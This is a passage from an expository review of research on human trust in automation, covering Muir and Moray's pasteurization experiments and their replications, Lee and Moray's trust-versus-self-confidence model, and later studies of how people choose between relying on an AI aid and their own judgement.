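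The operator always runs the heater by hand, setting the temperature and flow of the steam. She can run the pump in manual mode, where she types in a target speed, or in automatic mode, where the system sets the speed to match the flow of raw milk into the plant. She can switch modes at any time, and the screen shows which one is on.

Faults could affect the pump's control, its display, or both. In the rebuilt plant, a control fault made the pump run either a constant 10% above its target or at a random speed around the target, with a standard deviation of 2%. A display fault made the screen show the wrong speed, again by a constant 10% or at random. If the operator asked for a speed of 50 and both errors were constant, the pump ran at 55 and the screen showed 60.5. Three kinds of control (exact, constant error and random error) and the same three kinds of display made nine versions of the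 plant, and each participant ran all nine.

An operator who understands a constant control fault can work around it. If a pump runs 10% fast, for example, she can get a speed of 50 by setting it to about 45.5. She can't do this with a random fault, because the right correction changes every time. This may explain Lee and See's report that small faults with unpredictable results reduced trust more than large constant ones.

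After each run, participants rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from no trust at all to extremely high trust. They gave separate ratings for their overall trust in the pump, its competence, predictability, dependability and responsibility, and their faith that it would cope with other states of the system in the future.

### What Muir and Moray found

Muir and Moray reported two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). As they had expected, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

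It is debatable whether this drop in trust was a mistake. A harmless fault doesn't affect today's output, so an operator who cares only about that has no reason to trust the pump less. But she can't see inside the pump, and a small error may be an early symptom of a larger one. In the same way, a new rattle in a car gives the driver a reason to trust it less, even if it still gets her to work on time.

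Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to another function of the same pump, but not to independent equipment or other systems. For example, an operator who catches the screen misreporting the pump's speed might start to doubt that the pump holds its speed. Her trust would then have high functional specificity between machines but lower specificity within one. This spread of distrust can be reasonable, but only if the two functions share a sensor.

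Operators' use of the automation correlated highly with their trust in it, and they preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Lee and See point out that this can let trust keep growing despite occasional faults, because an operator who has stopped checking may miss them.

Experience alone changed trust very little, with a few exceptions. This counts against the idea that people come to trust a machine simply by getting used to it. But the operators had already practiced before the experimental sessions began. In Jieun Lee's version, which followed the original procedure, people trained for at least eight sessions and couldn't go on until their performance stayed above 80% for four runs. Familiarity would be most likely to change trust during training like this, and by the end of it operators may already have decided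 how much to trust the pump.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Muir and Moray's most surprising result was that trust was based first on faith and last on predictability, the reverse of the order Muir's theory predicted. Many later researchers cited this order, but nobody tested it directly for decades.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, one with engineering students, as in the original study. In both, dependability again came first, and predictability and faith developed later. The replications therefore supported neither Muir's predicted order nor the order she and Moray reported. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so a separate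 group has yet to confirm their results.

Jieun Lee's dissertation appears to describe the 2021 experiment, and it shows how the researchers decided which basis of trust came first. At four points, they used participants' ratings of predictability, dependability and faith to predict their ratings of overall trust. The table gives the share of the variation in overall trust that each rating explained alone, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

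| When participants gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| After a session without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability is ahead in every row, but the estimates are very imprecise because they come from only nine people. Twelve men took part, and Lee removed three because they let the vat run empty and crashed the plant. The 0.45 for faith in the top row corresponds to a correlation of 0.67, with a usual 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.92. The interval for dependability is about 0.77 to 0.99, so the two overlap. Muir and Moray had even fewer participants, so the evidence for their order is weaker still.

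The wording of the questions also favoured dependability. The questionnaire measured it by asking how far participants could count on the pump to do its job, which is almost the same as asking how far they trusted it, so the two answers were very likely to agree. This can't fully explain the different results, because the replication used Muir and Moray's own questionnaire, though in a Japanese translation.

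Competence and responsibility are similarly hard to tell apart. In the replication, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant, which contradicts Muir and Moray. But the competence question asked whether the pump performed its function properly, and the responsibility question asked whether it performed the task it was designed to do. Answers to the two were closely correlated (0.79 overall). Barber's idea of responsibility involves putting others' interests first, which has little meaning for a pump. Once researchers redefine it as doing the designed task, it overlaps heavily with competence.

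The replication also casts doubt on Lee and See's explanation for the order Muir and Moray found. Lee and See attributed it to operators having a written description before they had any experience, but participants in the replication also started with a detailed manual, and faith still didn't come first. Jieun Lee's later experiment with engineering students gives Lee and See some support, because faith was the best predictor when participants felt they understood how all the parts of the plant worked. The bases of trust may have no standard order, and which one leads may depend on what people know at the time, as Lee and See thought.

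FORRT's replication atlas entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* lists the 2021 experiment as a failed replication. That fits the results for the order of the bases of trust, but some of the original pattern reappeared. In Jieun Lee's data, people with higher trust ratings spent more time in automatic mode (a correlation of 0.31) and adjusted the pump by hand less often (−0.48). A random display fault reduced average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100 but did not significantly affect performance. This resembles Muir and Moray's finding that operators lose trust even when faults are harmless.

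Control faults had no significant overall effect on trust, even though a constant control error gave the lowest scores for pasteurizing milk. Participants seem to have reacted more to a screen that jumped about than to a pump that wasted milk. Nine people are too few to show that control faults don't matter, but the result suggests that people respond to the faults they can see, which are not always the most damaging ones.

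Participants in the replication also used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants did. Jieun Lee suggests this is because people have grown used to automation since the 1980s. If so, familiarity with technology in general would affect how people treat a machine they have never used. But the replication also differed in country, language and software, any of which could have affected how much people used the automatic pump.

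### Faults and the inertia of trust

Muir and Moray's experiments showed what reduces trust. In 1992, Lee and Moray asked how long the reduction lasts. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Some faults were transient, and the plant then returned to normal, while others continued.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that both transient and lasting faults affected trust over several trials. After a transient fault, trust fell and then gradually recovered. A lasting fault caused a longer decline, until operators understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. Trust then grew again although the fault remained, but according to Jieun Lee it didn't return to its earlier level.

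The recovery of trust during a lasting fault suggests that the operators were learning. The pump had not improved, but they now knew what it would do and could allow for it. This made the pump more useful to them, so their trust rose. If trust were compared only with the pump's accuracy, the same rise would look like a drift toward overtrust.

Lee and Moray first analysed their data with a regression, a method for finding the weighted sum of several factors that best matches an outcome. Two factors affected trust, the presence of a fault and the plant's performance. Performance was total output divided by total input, so a plant that turned 100 litres of raw juice into 85 litres of pasteurized juice would score 85%. Both factors mattered because operators can sometimes compensate for a fault and keep output high, but they still know that something is wrong.

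This regression has no memory. It gives the same trust for any two trials with the same performance and the same fault, even if one comes after a week of perfect operation and the other comes right after a breakdown. Lee and Moray therefore developed an equation that includes the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give it in this form:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

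Here T(t) is trust on trial *t*, P is performance, F is the fault, and t − 1 is the previous trial. A₁ is the weight of performance and A₂ is the weight of faults, which is negative if faults reduce trust. The three φ terms determine how much of the previous trial carries over, and a(t) is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

The first term, φ₁T(t − 1), represents the inertia of trust. Suppose that an operator's trust is normally 8 out of 10, that a fault on trial 10 reduces it by 3 points, and that 70% of any drop remains on the next trial. If we ignore the other carry-over terms and assume that the plant works perfectly after trial 10, trust is 3 points below normal on trial 10, 2.1 below on trial 11 and about 1.5 below on trial 12.

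| Trial | Pump | Trust without inertia | Trust with inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | works | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | has a fault | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | works | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 12 | works | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 13 | works | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 14 | works | 8.0 | 7.3 |

About half of the drop disappears in two trials, but the operator needs ten good trials before her trust is within a tenth of a point of normal. Inertia also slows the response to a lasting fault. If a fault takes away 1 point on each trial and 70% of the earlier loss remains, trust is 1 point below normal after the first trial, 1.7 after the second and about 2.2 after the third, and it settles about 3.3 points below normal.

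Lee and Moray chose to look back only one trial because the data supported it. The software they used added earlier trials to the equation one at a time and checked whether the fit improved, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed. Going back two trials brought no improvement, so Lee and Moray concluded that people in their experiment didn't use more than one trial of history. Earlier trials still affect trust in the equation, because the previous trial's trust already includes their effect. In the table, for example, trust is still 0.7 points low on trial 14.

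By the definition of calibration, the operator in the table distrusts the pump on trials 11 to 14, because it works perfectly and she rates it below 8. Her trust has low temporal specificity. But returning to 8 after one good trial would be rash, because she doesn't know whether someone has repaired the fault or whether it will come back. Each good trial gives her a little more evidence. Inertia is clearly an error only if her trust still recovers slowly after she gets better information, such as a technician's report that the broken part has been replaced.

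Some of the inertia may also come from the method. People who rate their trust 60 times may remember their last answer and adjust it slightly, so their ratings could change more slowly than their trust does.

Lee and See suggest another reason why trust fails to recover completely after a fault. To see how well a pump controller works, the operator has to let it control the pump. If she switches to manual during the fault and stays there, she never sees that the controller is working again, so she has no new reason to trust it. This is less of a problem with automation that only gives information, because someone can ignore a weather forecast every day and still notice that it is usually right.

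Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticise the equation for not explaining why trust should be a weighted sum of these factors. They also argue that it may apply only to experiments like Lee and Moray's, because it needs a measure of performance and a record of faults for every trial. Later researchers have proposed equations that depend on people's beliefs about the automation instead.

### Trust minus self-confidence

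An equation for trust doesn't predict what operators will do, because an operator who loses trust in the controller may still leave it on if she thinks she would do worse. In their next study, published in 1994, Lee and Moray therefore asked participants to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

They found that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. Past use and individual bias also mattered. In symbols, the account is:

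U(t) = φU(t − 1) + A[T(t) − S(t)] + B + a(t)

U(t) is how much an operator uses the automatic controller on trial *t*, for instance as a percentage of the time. T(t) is her trust and S(t) is her self-confidence. φ determines how much of her previous use carries over, A is the weight of the difference between trust and self-confidence, and B is her individual bias toward automatic or manual control. As before, a(t) is random variation.

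Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ is 0.6, A is 5 percentage points for each point on the rating scale, and B is 20. If the operator trusts the controller as much as she trusts herself, the difference is zero and her use settles at 50%, because 0.6 × 50 + 20 = 50. Then a fault leaves her trust 3 points below her self-confidence. She uses the controller 35% of the time on the next trial (0.6 × 50 − 15 + 20 = 35) and 26% on the one after. If her ratings don't change, her use eventually settles at 12.5%.

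A second operator has the same ratings but a stronger liking for automation, so B is 32. She uses the controller 80% of the time when her trust equals her self-confidence, and 42.5% of the time when her trust is 3 points below her self-confidence. A prediction based only on the ratings would be wrong for at least one of these two operators.

In the equation, use of automation has inertia separate from that of trust. A fault reduces trust, which takes several trials to recover, and use responds gradually to changes in trust. Operators could therefore avoid a controller for some time after it has started working properly. The inertia in use needn't have anything to do with attitudes. Switching modes takes effort, and an operator who has the plant running smoothly may see no reason to disturb it.

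#### Why the difference matters

Under this account, trust alone is a poor predictor of use. If two operators both rate their trust in the controller at 7 out of 10, but one rates her own ability at 9 and the other rates hers at 4, the first should tend toward manual control and the second toward automatic. This may help explain the weak correlation between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens found.

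In Lee and Moray's account, operators' use of automation depends on the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. Experience can therefore lead an operator to use a controller less even as she trusts it more, because people who practise with a plant learn about the controller and also learn to run the pump by hand. Suppose that over three days an operator's trust rises from 6 to 7 and her self-confidence from 4 to 8. Trust minus self-confidence falls from +2 to −1, so she should now use the controller less. A researcher who recorded only her use would wrongly conclude that experience had made her distrust the automation.

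Such cases are possible only if trust and self-confidence are separate attitudes, so that people don't simply trust machines more whenever they doubt themselves. Lee and Moray tested this with a multitrait-multimethod analysis, which measures several characteristics in several ways and checks whether measures of the same characteristic agree more with one another than with measures of the others. Lee and See report that trust in a controller was independent of self-confidence.

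Taking the difference between trust and self-confidence assumes that a point on one scale equals a point on the other, but people may not use the two scales in the same way. It also implies that an operator who rates both at 9 will behave like one who rates both at 2. The second operator might instead call for help or slow the plant down, but the experiment offered only manual or automatic control.

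#### How well the rule predicted use

The abstract of John Lee's dissertation reports that the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Lee and See give the range as 60% to 86%. These figures are high for research on human behaviour, but they are for the whole equation, which includes past use and individual bias. If an operator kept a pump on automatic for the first 30 trials and on manual for the last 30, predicting that she would repeat her previous choice would be right on every trial but one, without any information about her trust. To find out how much trust and self-confidence add, researchers would need to compare the full equation with one that contains only past use and bias.

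Behaviour may also influence the ratings. Someone who has just run the pump by hand for a whole trial may rate her self-confidence higher and her trust in the controller lower to make her answers match what she did. The equation would then fit well even if trust had little influence on the choice. Lee and Moray controlled when the faults occurred, but they couldn't directly set anyone's trust or self-confidence.

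In Lee's third experiment, which used different faults, the equation still described operators' use of automation. The individual biases from the equation also corresponded to the general attitudes toward automation that operators expressed separately. The biases therefore probably reflect something real about the operators, rather than just absorbing whatever the model fails to explain.

In his fourth experiment, Lee studied what information operators looked at while they ran the plant. They monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, as in Muir and Moray's study. He also found that checking things in certain orders was a sign of poor performance.

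#### Two operators who drift apart

Lee and See argue that trust and use can reinforce each other until an operator settles on fully automatic or fully manual control. Suppose one new operator trusts a pump's automatic controller slightly more than herself, and another trusts it slightly less than himself. The first leaves the pump on automatic, sees it work and trusts it more. The second runs the pump by hand, gets better at it and learns nothing new about the controller. After a few days the first uses only automatic control and the second only manual, though they started almost alike with the same controller.

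Jieun Lee's replication contains a possible example of small differences growing. Three of her nine participants ran the pump only by hand, and another three ran it only on automatic. These participants may have had strong preferences from the start, so the pattern doesn't prove that small differences grew. Either way, the same number of sessions gave people very different amounts of experience with the automation. Those who always used manual control became more familiar with the plant but hardly any more familiar with its automatic controller.

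### Small samples and simulated risks

The experiments collected many ratings from few people. Jieun Lee's correlation between trust and automatic use, for example, used 324 ratings from nine people, who each completed 36 runs. Ratings from one person resemble each other, so these contain much less information than ratings from 324 people would. Running many trials per person is useful for studying how trust changes over time, which was Lee and Moray's main purpose, but much less useful for finding out how common a pattern is.

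Jieun Lee excluded three participants, all of whom had failed to control the vat, and this may also have affected the results. Their trust or self-confidence might have been the furthest from their actual ability, so researchers studying misuse would have particular reason to keep them.

Lee and See call these simulations microworlds, which are simplified versions of real systems that keep the essential parts and leave out complications so that researchers can control the experiment. A simulated plant also leaves out danger. Jieun Lee paid her participants 2,460 yen per session, so they lost little if they burned the milk. When Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's equation for fighter pilots, they added a term for danger, noting that the original data came from "benign process observation and control environments". The equation may work in a dangerous setting with different weights,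 or danger may change how people decide, and data from a safe plant can't show which is true.

Faults were also far more common than in most real plants. Eight of the nine versions of Jieun Lee's plant had a control fault, a display fault or both, and participants knew before they began that equipment problems might occur. Someone who expects faults may watch for them and recover quickly from each one. A plant operator who has gone two years without a fault may react very differently to her first, and a three-day laboratory study can't reproduce that experience.

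The experiments are better at showing that trust changes than at showing whether it is justified, because trust ratings and the pump's accuracy are on different scales. Researchers can still check whether better pumps got higher ratings. In Jieun Lee's replication, the fault-free plant averaged 84 out of 100, and the plant with a random control fault and an accurate display averaged 85. All nine versions scored between 73 and 85. This looks like poor resolution, although the random fault was small enough that many participants may not have noticed it.

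## Later tests of trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray found that operators tend to use an automatic controller when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Their evidence came from a single simulated plant, where each pump ran on either automatic or manual control. Other researchers have since measured trust, self-confidence or both in drivers, students and pathologists, often with machines that only give advice. In some of these studies, self-confidence predicted people's behavior better than trust in the machine did.

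### Drivers in a familiar and an unfamiliar city

In *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings* (1997), Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz asked how often traffic information can be wrong before drivers stop accepting it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes the experiment in detail.

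All 48 drivers knew Seattle. Each made four simulated trips, two across Seattle and two across an invented place called New City, assembled from videos of other roads in the region. New City's road network was Seattle's, rotated by 90 degrees. Each trip had seven stretches of road, and drivers had to ask the system how heavy the traffic was on a stretch before they could take it. They began each trip with a $15 bonus, lost a little for every slow choice, and lost half of what remained whenever they drove into heavy traffic. The information was always right on the first two trips. On the last two, it was right for five of the seven stretches (71%) for half of the drivers and for three of the seven (43%) for the others.

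After every stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. Self-confidence averaged 76.6 in Seattle and 71.7 in New City, while trust was much the same in both. Under Lee and Moray's rule, drivers should therefore have used the system less in Seattle, and their losses suggest that they did. Even with perfect information, they lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked about traffic roughly as often in both cities, so they had the same help in Seattle but used it less.

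The drivers' routes complicate this explanation. Before each trip, they marked on a paper map the route they would normally take. If they had ignored the system in Seattle because they preferred their own plans, they should have followed those plans more closely there than in New City. But on the first and last trips, they followed 48% of the planned route in Seattle and 67% in New City. On the other two trips, the cities didn't differ. Perhaps people who know a city well also feel free to improvise, which would fit with high self-confidence, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

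The researchers also compared averages, so they didn't test whether each driver followed the system when her trust exceeded her self-confidence. They warn that trust minus self-confidence behaved less regularly than either rating alone. On the second trip, for instance, the two groups of drivers already differed on this measure, although both had received only perfect information. Subtracting one rating from another combines the errors in both. If each rating is typically off from a person's real attitude by 10 points, and the two errors are unrelated, the difference will typically be off by about 14.

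### Students and pilots

Victor Riley, a human factors researcher, studied people who could do a computer task by hand or leave it to automation. He found that their self-confidence influenced how much they used the automation, although it was a poor guide to their skill at the task. People who did badly by hand were no more likely than others to use the automation.

Riley (1996) also found that professional pilots used the automation more than students did. Pilots work with automation every day, so familiarity with machines in general may have made them readier to use a new one. In Lee and Moray's equation, pilots might have a larger individual bias toward automatic control. But pilots also differ from students in age, training and occupation, and any of these could explain the result.

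### Three experiments with automation that people could switch on

Most later researchers studied aids that are always present. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, returned to automation that people can switch on and off. She thought earlier experiments on it were too small or changed too many things at once, and she wanted to know whether people use automation more when a task is harder.

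In her first experiment, about 150 students did two jobs at once in a simulated warehouse. They watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. They also matched codes on packages. An alert told them when to dispatch the truck and was right for 13 trucks out of 15. After working both with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice once when the codes were easy to match and once when they were hard.

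The students who never turned the alert on trusted it less than the others and had the most confidence in themselves. Trust minus self-confidence separated the groups clearly, as Lee and Moray would expect. But Patton asked for the ratings after the students had made their choice and worked with it, so their behaviour may have influenced the ratings, as it may have in Lee and Moray's study.

The average ratings also fit poorly with a simple comparison of trust and self-confidence. Self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and trust about 5.4, yet more than half of the students turned the alert on. This makes sense if they didn't see the alert as a replacement for themselves. An operator who puts a pump on automatic stops setting its speed, but a student with the alert on could still watch the truck, so she could use the alert without thinking it was better than her.

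Students who started by hand later used the alert more than students who started with it. Patton had expected the opposite, because those who started with the alert would have grown used to it. The gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups, so the rule can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that students who had first struggled without the alert noticed more clearly how much it helped. Moray and colleagues (2000) had found that starting by hand makes people more confident in themselves, which under the rule should make them use automation less.

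#### Searching for a hostile ship

For the other two experiments, Patton recruited people online. They moved a ship around a screen and tried to work out which other ship was chasing them or copying their movements. An aid highlighted ships that looked suspicious, and after some practice participants could choose on each trial whether to turn it on.

In the second experiment, 50 participants identified the hostile ship and its behaviour 43% of the time with the aid and 26% without it. But how well people did alone was unrelated to how often they used the aid (a correlation of 0.007). Some people kept refusing it even though they were right less than 20% of the time without it. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with use. Patton counts this as agreeing with the earlier research, but the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

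The third experiment, with 86 participants, gave the rule its best support but also showed its limits. With only two other ships, average trust (3.20) and self-confidence (3.31) were almost equal, and people turned the aid on in 45% of trials. With 28 ships, trust was slightly higher at 3.49, self-confidence was down to 2.17, and people turned the aid on in 83% of trials. The choices in the two conditions came from different people, but the averages changed together as the rule implies, with self-confidence changing much more than trust.

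The rule was much worse at predicting which individuals would use the aid. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. Self-confidence alone correlated almost as strongly (−0.28), but trust alone correlated at only 0.12. When Patton entered the number of ships, the ratings and perceived difficulty into one regression, the number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use, but trust didn't.

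Ten percent is far less than the 60% or more that Lee and Moray's equation explained, but the two figures measure different things. Lee and Moray followed a few operators over many trials, and their equation included each operator's past use and individual bias. Patton asked whether people with a larger gap between trust and self-confidence use automation more than other people do. One person might rate every machine a 4, and another might never go above 3. Comparing their ratings would then do little to predict what either will do, even if each turns to the aid whenever their self-confidence falls.

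Instead of subtracting ratings, Patton asked people directly whether the automation was better at the task than they were. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.24 with use, so the rule still predicted use poorly.

### Deciding whether to rely on AI

One of the closest recent tests is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day trip and answered questions about pictures. For each question, they either answered it themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right and how confident they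 were in their own ability.

Both ratings predicted the choice. Ten more points of belief in the AI raised the estimated odds of delegating by about 21% when self-confidence stayed the same, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14% when belief in the AI stayed the same. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, the first change would raise that chance to about 55%, and the second would lower it to about 46%.

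If people subtract self-confidence from trust, the two effects should be the same size. The estimates differ a little, but they are uncertain enough that the gap could be due to chance. When both ratings rise by ten points, the odds of delegating change by only about 4%, close to the zero change that subtraction predicts. The rule may work better here than in Patton's experiments because people had to choose between the AI and themselves, and because both ratings concerned getting the answer right.

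However, the participants' beliefs about the AI were often out of date. After each answer, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as an ideal reasoner would. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task believing the AI 10 points more accurate began the next believing it about 3 points more accurate. Beliefs formed during the picture task were a poor guide to the grammar task, where the AI was right less than half the time. People could therefore follow the rule and still hand questions to an AI that would get most of them wrong.

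Chong and colleagues (2022) had reached a different result with chess problems in *Human Confidence in Artificial Intelligence and in Themselves*. People's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They also sometimes blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. This lowers their self-confidence when their trust in the AI should fall instead, so under the rule they rely more on an AI that is performing badly.

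#### Experience and confidence among pathologists

Experts have more reason than most people to trust their own judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI's prediction in front of them. The researchers measured reliance by how far the second estimate lay from the first, compared with how far it still lay from the AI's:

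reliance = |second − first| / (|second − AI| + |second − first|)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI gives 60% and she then changes her estimate to 50%, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average reliance was 0.51.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band. Reliance was also slightly lower when pathologists had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though this result was borderline statistically significant. Both findings fit the rule, although the study measured confidence but not trust.

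Confidence in the second estimate had the opposite effect. Pathologists relied more on the AI when they felt more sure of the answer they gave with its help. Lee and Moray used "self-confidence" to mean confidence in working alone, but someone may feel surer of her second estimate because the AI agrees with her. A question about "confidence" can therefore measure either kind of confidence, depending on when researchers ask it.

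The measure of reliance ignores the direction of the change, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and this could affect the finding about experience. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she then changes her estimate to 30%, she has moved away from the AI but still scores 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. A pathologist who ignores the AI will also score above zero if her estimates vary from one week to the next. Experienced pathologists' estimates may just be steadier, which would lower their scores even if they gave the AI's advice as much weight as everyone else did.

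#### Confidence and checking

People who use AI also have to decide how carefully to check its work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs about 936 examples of their use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking. It also can't show whether confidence in the AI leads people to check less, or whether people who seldom check never find reasons to lose confidence.

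### Choosing the more able party

These studies describe what people do, not whether they should follow the rule. If two options are otherwise equal, choosing the one that is more often right seems sensible, but people can only compare what they believe about their own ability and the machine's.

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. She believes that the aid is right 75% of the time and that she is right 85% of the time, so she works alone. Over 200 cases, she makes 60 mistakes instead of the 40 she would have made by following the aid.

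| What she corrects | Believes the aid is right | Believes she is right | Choice | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 85% | Works alone | 70% |
| Her belief about the aid | 80% | 85% | Works alone | 70% |
| Her belief about herself | 75% | 70% | Uses the aid | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | Uses the aid | 80% |

She disuses the aid mostly because she misjudges her own ability by 15 points, while she misjudges the aid's by only 5. Telling her exactly how accurate the aid is would calibrate her trust perfectly, but she still wouldn't use it. A researcher who measured only her trust would find mild distrust and might wrongly conclude that it had caused the disuse.

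More generally, let *a* be the aid's accuracy and *s* the person's own, and let *e*ₐ and *e*ₛ be how far she overestimates each. She chooses the aid when *a* + *e*ₐ is greater than *s* + *e*ₛ, which is the same as

*a* − *s* > *e*ₛ − *e*ₐ

In the example, the left side is 10 points and the right side is 15 − (−5) = 20, so she works alone. If she overestimated both herself and the aid by 15 points, the errors would cancel and she would choose the aid. Someone can therefore badly misjudge both and still choose correctly, if the errors are in the same direction and similar in size. Underestimating oneself can lead to the opposite mistake, handing work to a machine that does it worse.

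#### How well people judge themselves

In Liu, Fuld and Wickens's 1993 experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that exactly copied their own performance. This preference did not hurt their results, but it would have if the automation had been slightly better.

People tend to overestimate themselves most on difficult tasks, which are often the tasks where they could most use help. In Patton's warehouse, students matched 93% of the easy codes and 81% of the hard ones, and dispatched fewer trucks on time when the codes were hard. They rated the hard condition as more work but were no less confident that they could dispatch trucks. Horrey and colleagues (2009) found that drivers rated driving while doing a second task as no harder than driving alone, even though they performed significantly worse when doing both.

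He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people rely on AI more appropriately when they assess themselves more accurately. Among their 249 participants, those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. Some participants received a tutorial showing that the AI's advice could be wrong. The tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But it could make reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. Giving everyone the same tutorial without first checking whether they overestimate or underestimate themselves would therefore be risky.

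To compare their own accuracy with a machine's, people need feedback that marks their answers and the machine's separately. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues got this whenever they answered for themselves. Patton's ship hunters learned only whether their final answer was correct, so a participant who rejected the aid and got the answer wrong couldn't tell from the feedback whether the aid would have been right.

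#### Combining instead of choosing

Even someone who knows both accuracies exactly may not do best by always relying on the more accurate party. Suppose again that the aid is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, that the questions have yes-or-no answers, and that the two make mistakes independently. In 100 cases, on average, they will both be right in 56 and both wrong in 6. They will disagree in the other 38, where the aid will be right 24 times and the person 14 times.

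The person gets 80 answers right if she always follows the aid. If she recognises half of the cases in which she is right and the aid is wrong, and follows the aid in all the others, she gets 87. If she always knew whether she or the aid was right, she could get 94. She needs to know which of her answers to trust, and she can't work that out from a single judgement of her overall ability.

In the pathology study, the experts judged whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of an image, a level needed for one kind of DNA test. The AI's correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29 of 560 cases, while its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct one in 38. Consulting the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on this question, although the experts' percentage estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used it.

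### What the comparison leaves out

People consider more than accuracy when they decide whether to use automation. Bender et al. (2025) list trust, self-confidence, mental workload, the automation's reliability, and possibly the pilot's age as influences on whether pilots use automation.

The evidence on workload is mixed. Riley found that harder tasks didn't make people use automation more, and Patton found the same in a warehouse study. But in the warehouse, the task that got harder was matching codes, while the alert helped only with the trucks. In the ship experiments, the aid could help with the task that got harder, and people used it more when there were many more ships to search. In the third experiment, this held even after Patton accounted for self-confidence. Harder work may therefore lead people to use automation for reasons other than doubting themselves, such as wanting to save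 effort.

Time pressure has a similar effect. Half of the pathologists' estimates had a ten-second countdown, and reliance on the AI averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. A pathologist in a hurry can reasonably rely on the AI more, because she would be less accurate alone. But Rosbach and colleagues found that when wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

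Responsibility can make people reject a machine they know is better. A pathologist remains answerable for the diagnosis whether or not she follows the AI. Suppose she accepts that the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 70%. If she would blame herself equally for any mistake, she should use the AI. But if a mistake made by following a machine would feel 1.6 times as bad to her as one of her own, the AI's 20% error rate would feel as bad as a 32% error rate of her own, which is worse than her actual 30%. She will work alone, and telling her more about either accuracy won't change her mind. A hospital that blames doctors for overruling its software gives them the opposite incentive, and they may follow the software even when they know they are better.

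## Repeated-trial experiments on observed reliability

People who compare a machine with themselves need some idea of how well the machine works. It is hard to study how they form that idea in a pasteurization plant, because an operator who switches to manual control stops seeing what the controller does. Researchers have therefore built much simpler tasks, in which a computer aid gives a yes-or-no answer and the participant accepts or rejects it, over dozens or hundreds of trials. The researchers choose how often the aid is right and ask for a trust rating after every trial or every few trials, so they can compare each rating with the record the person had seen by then.

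### Four aids in a glass factory

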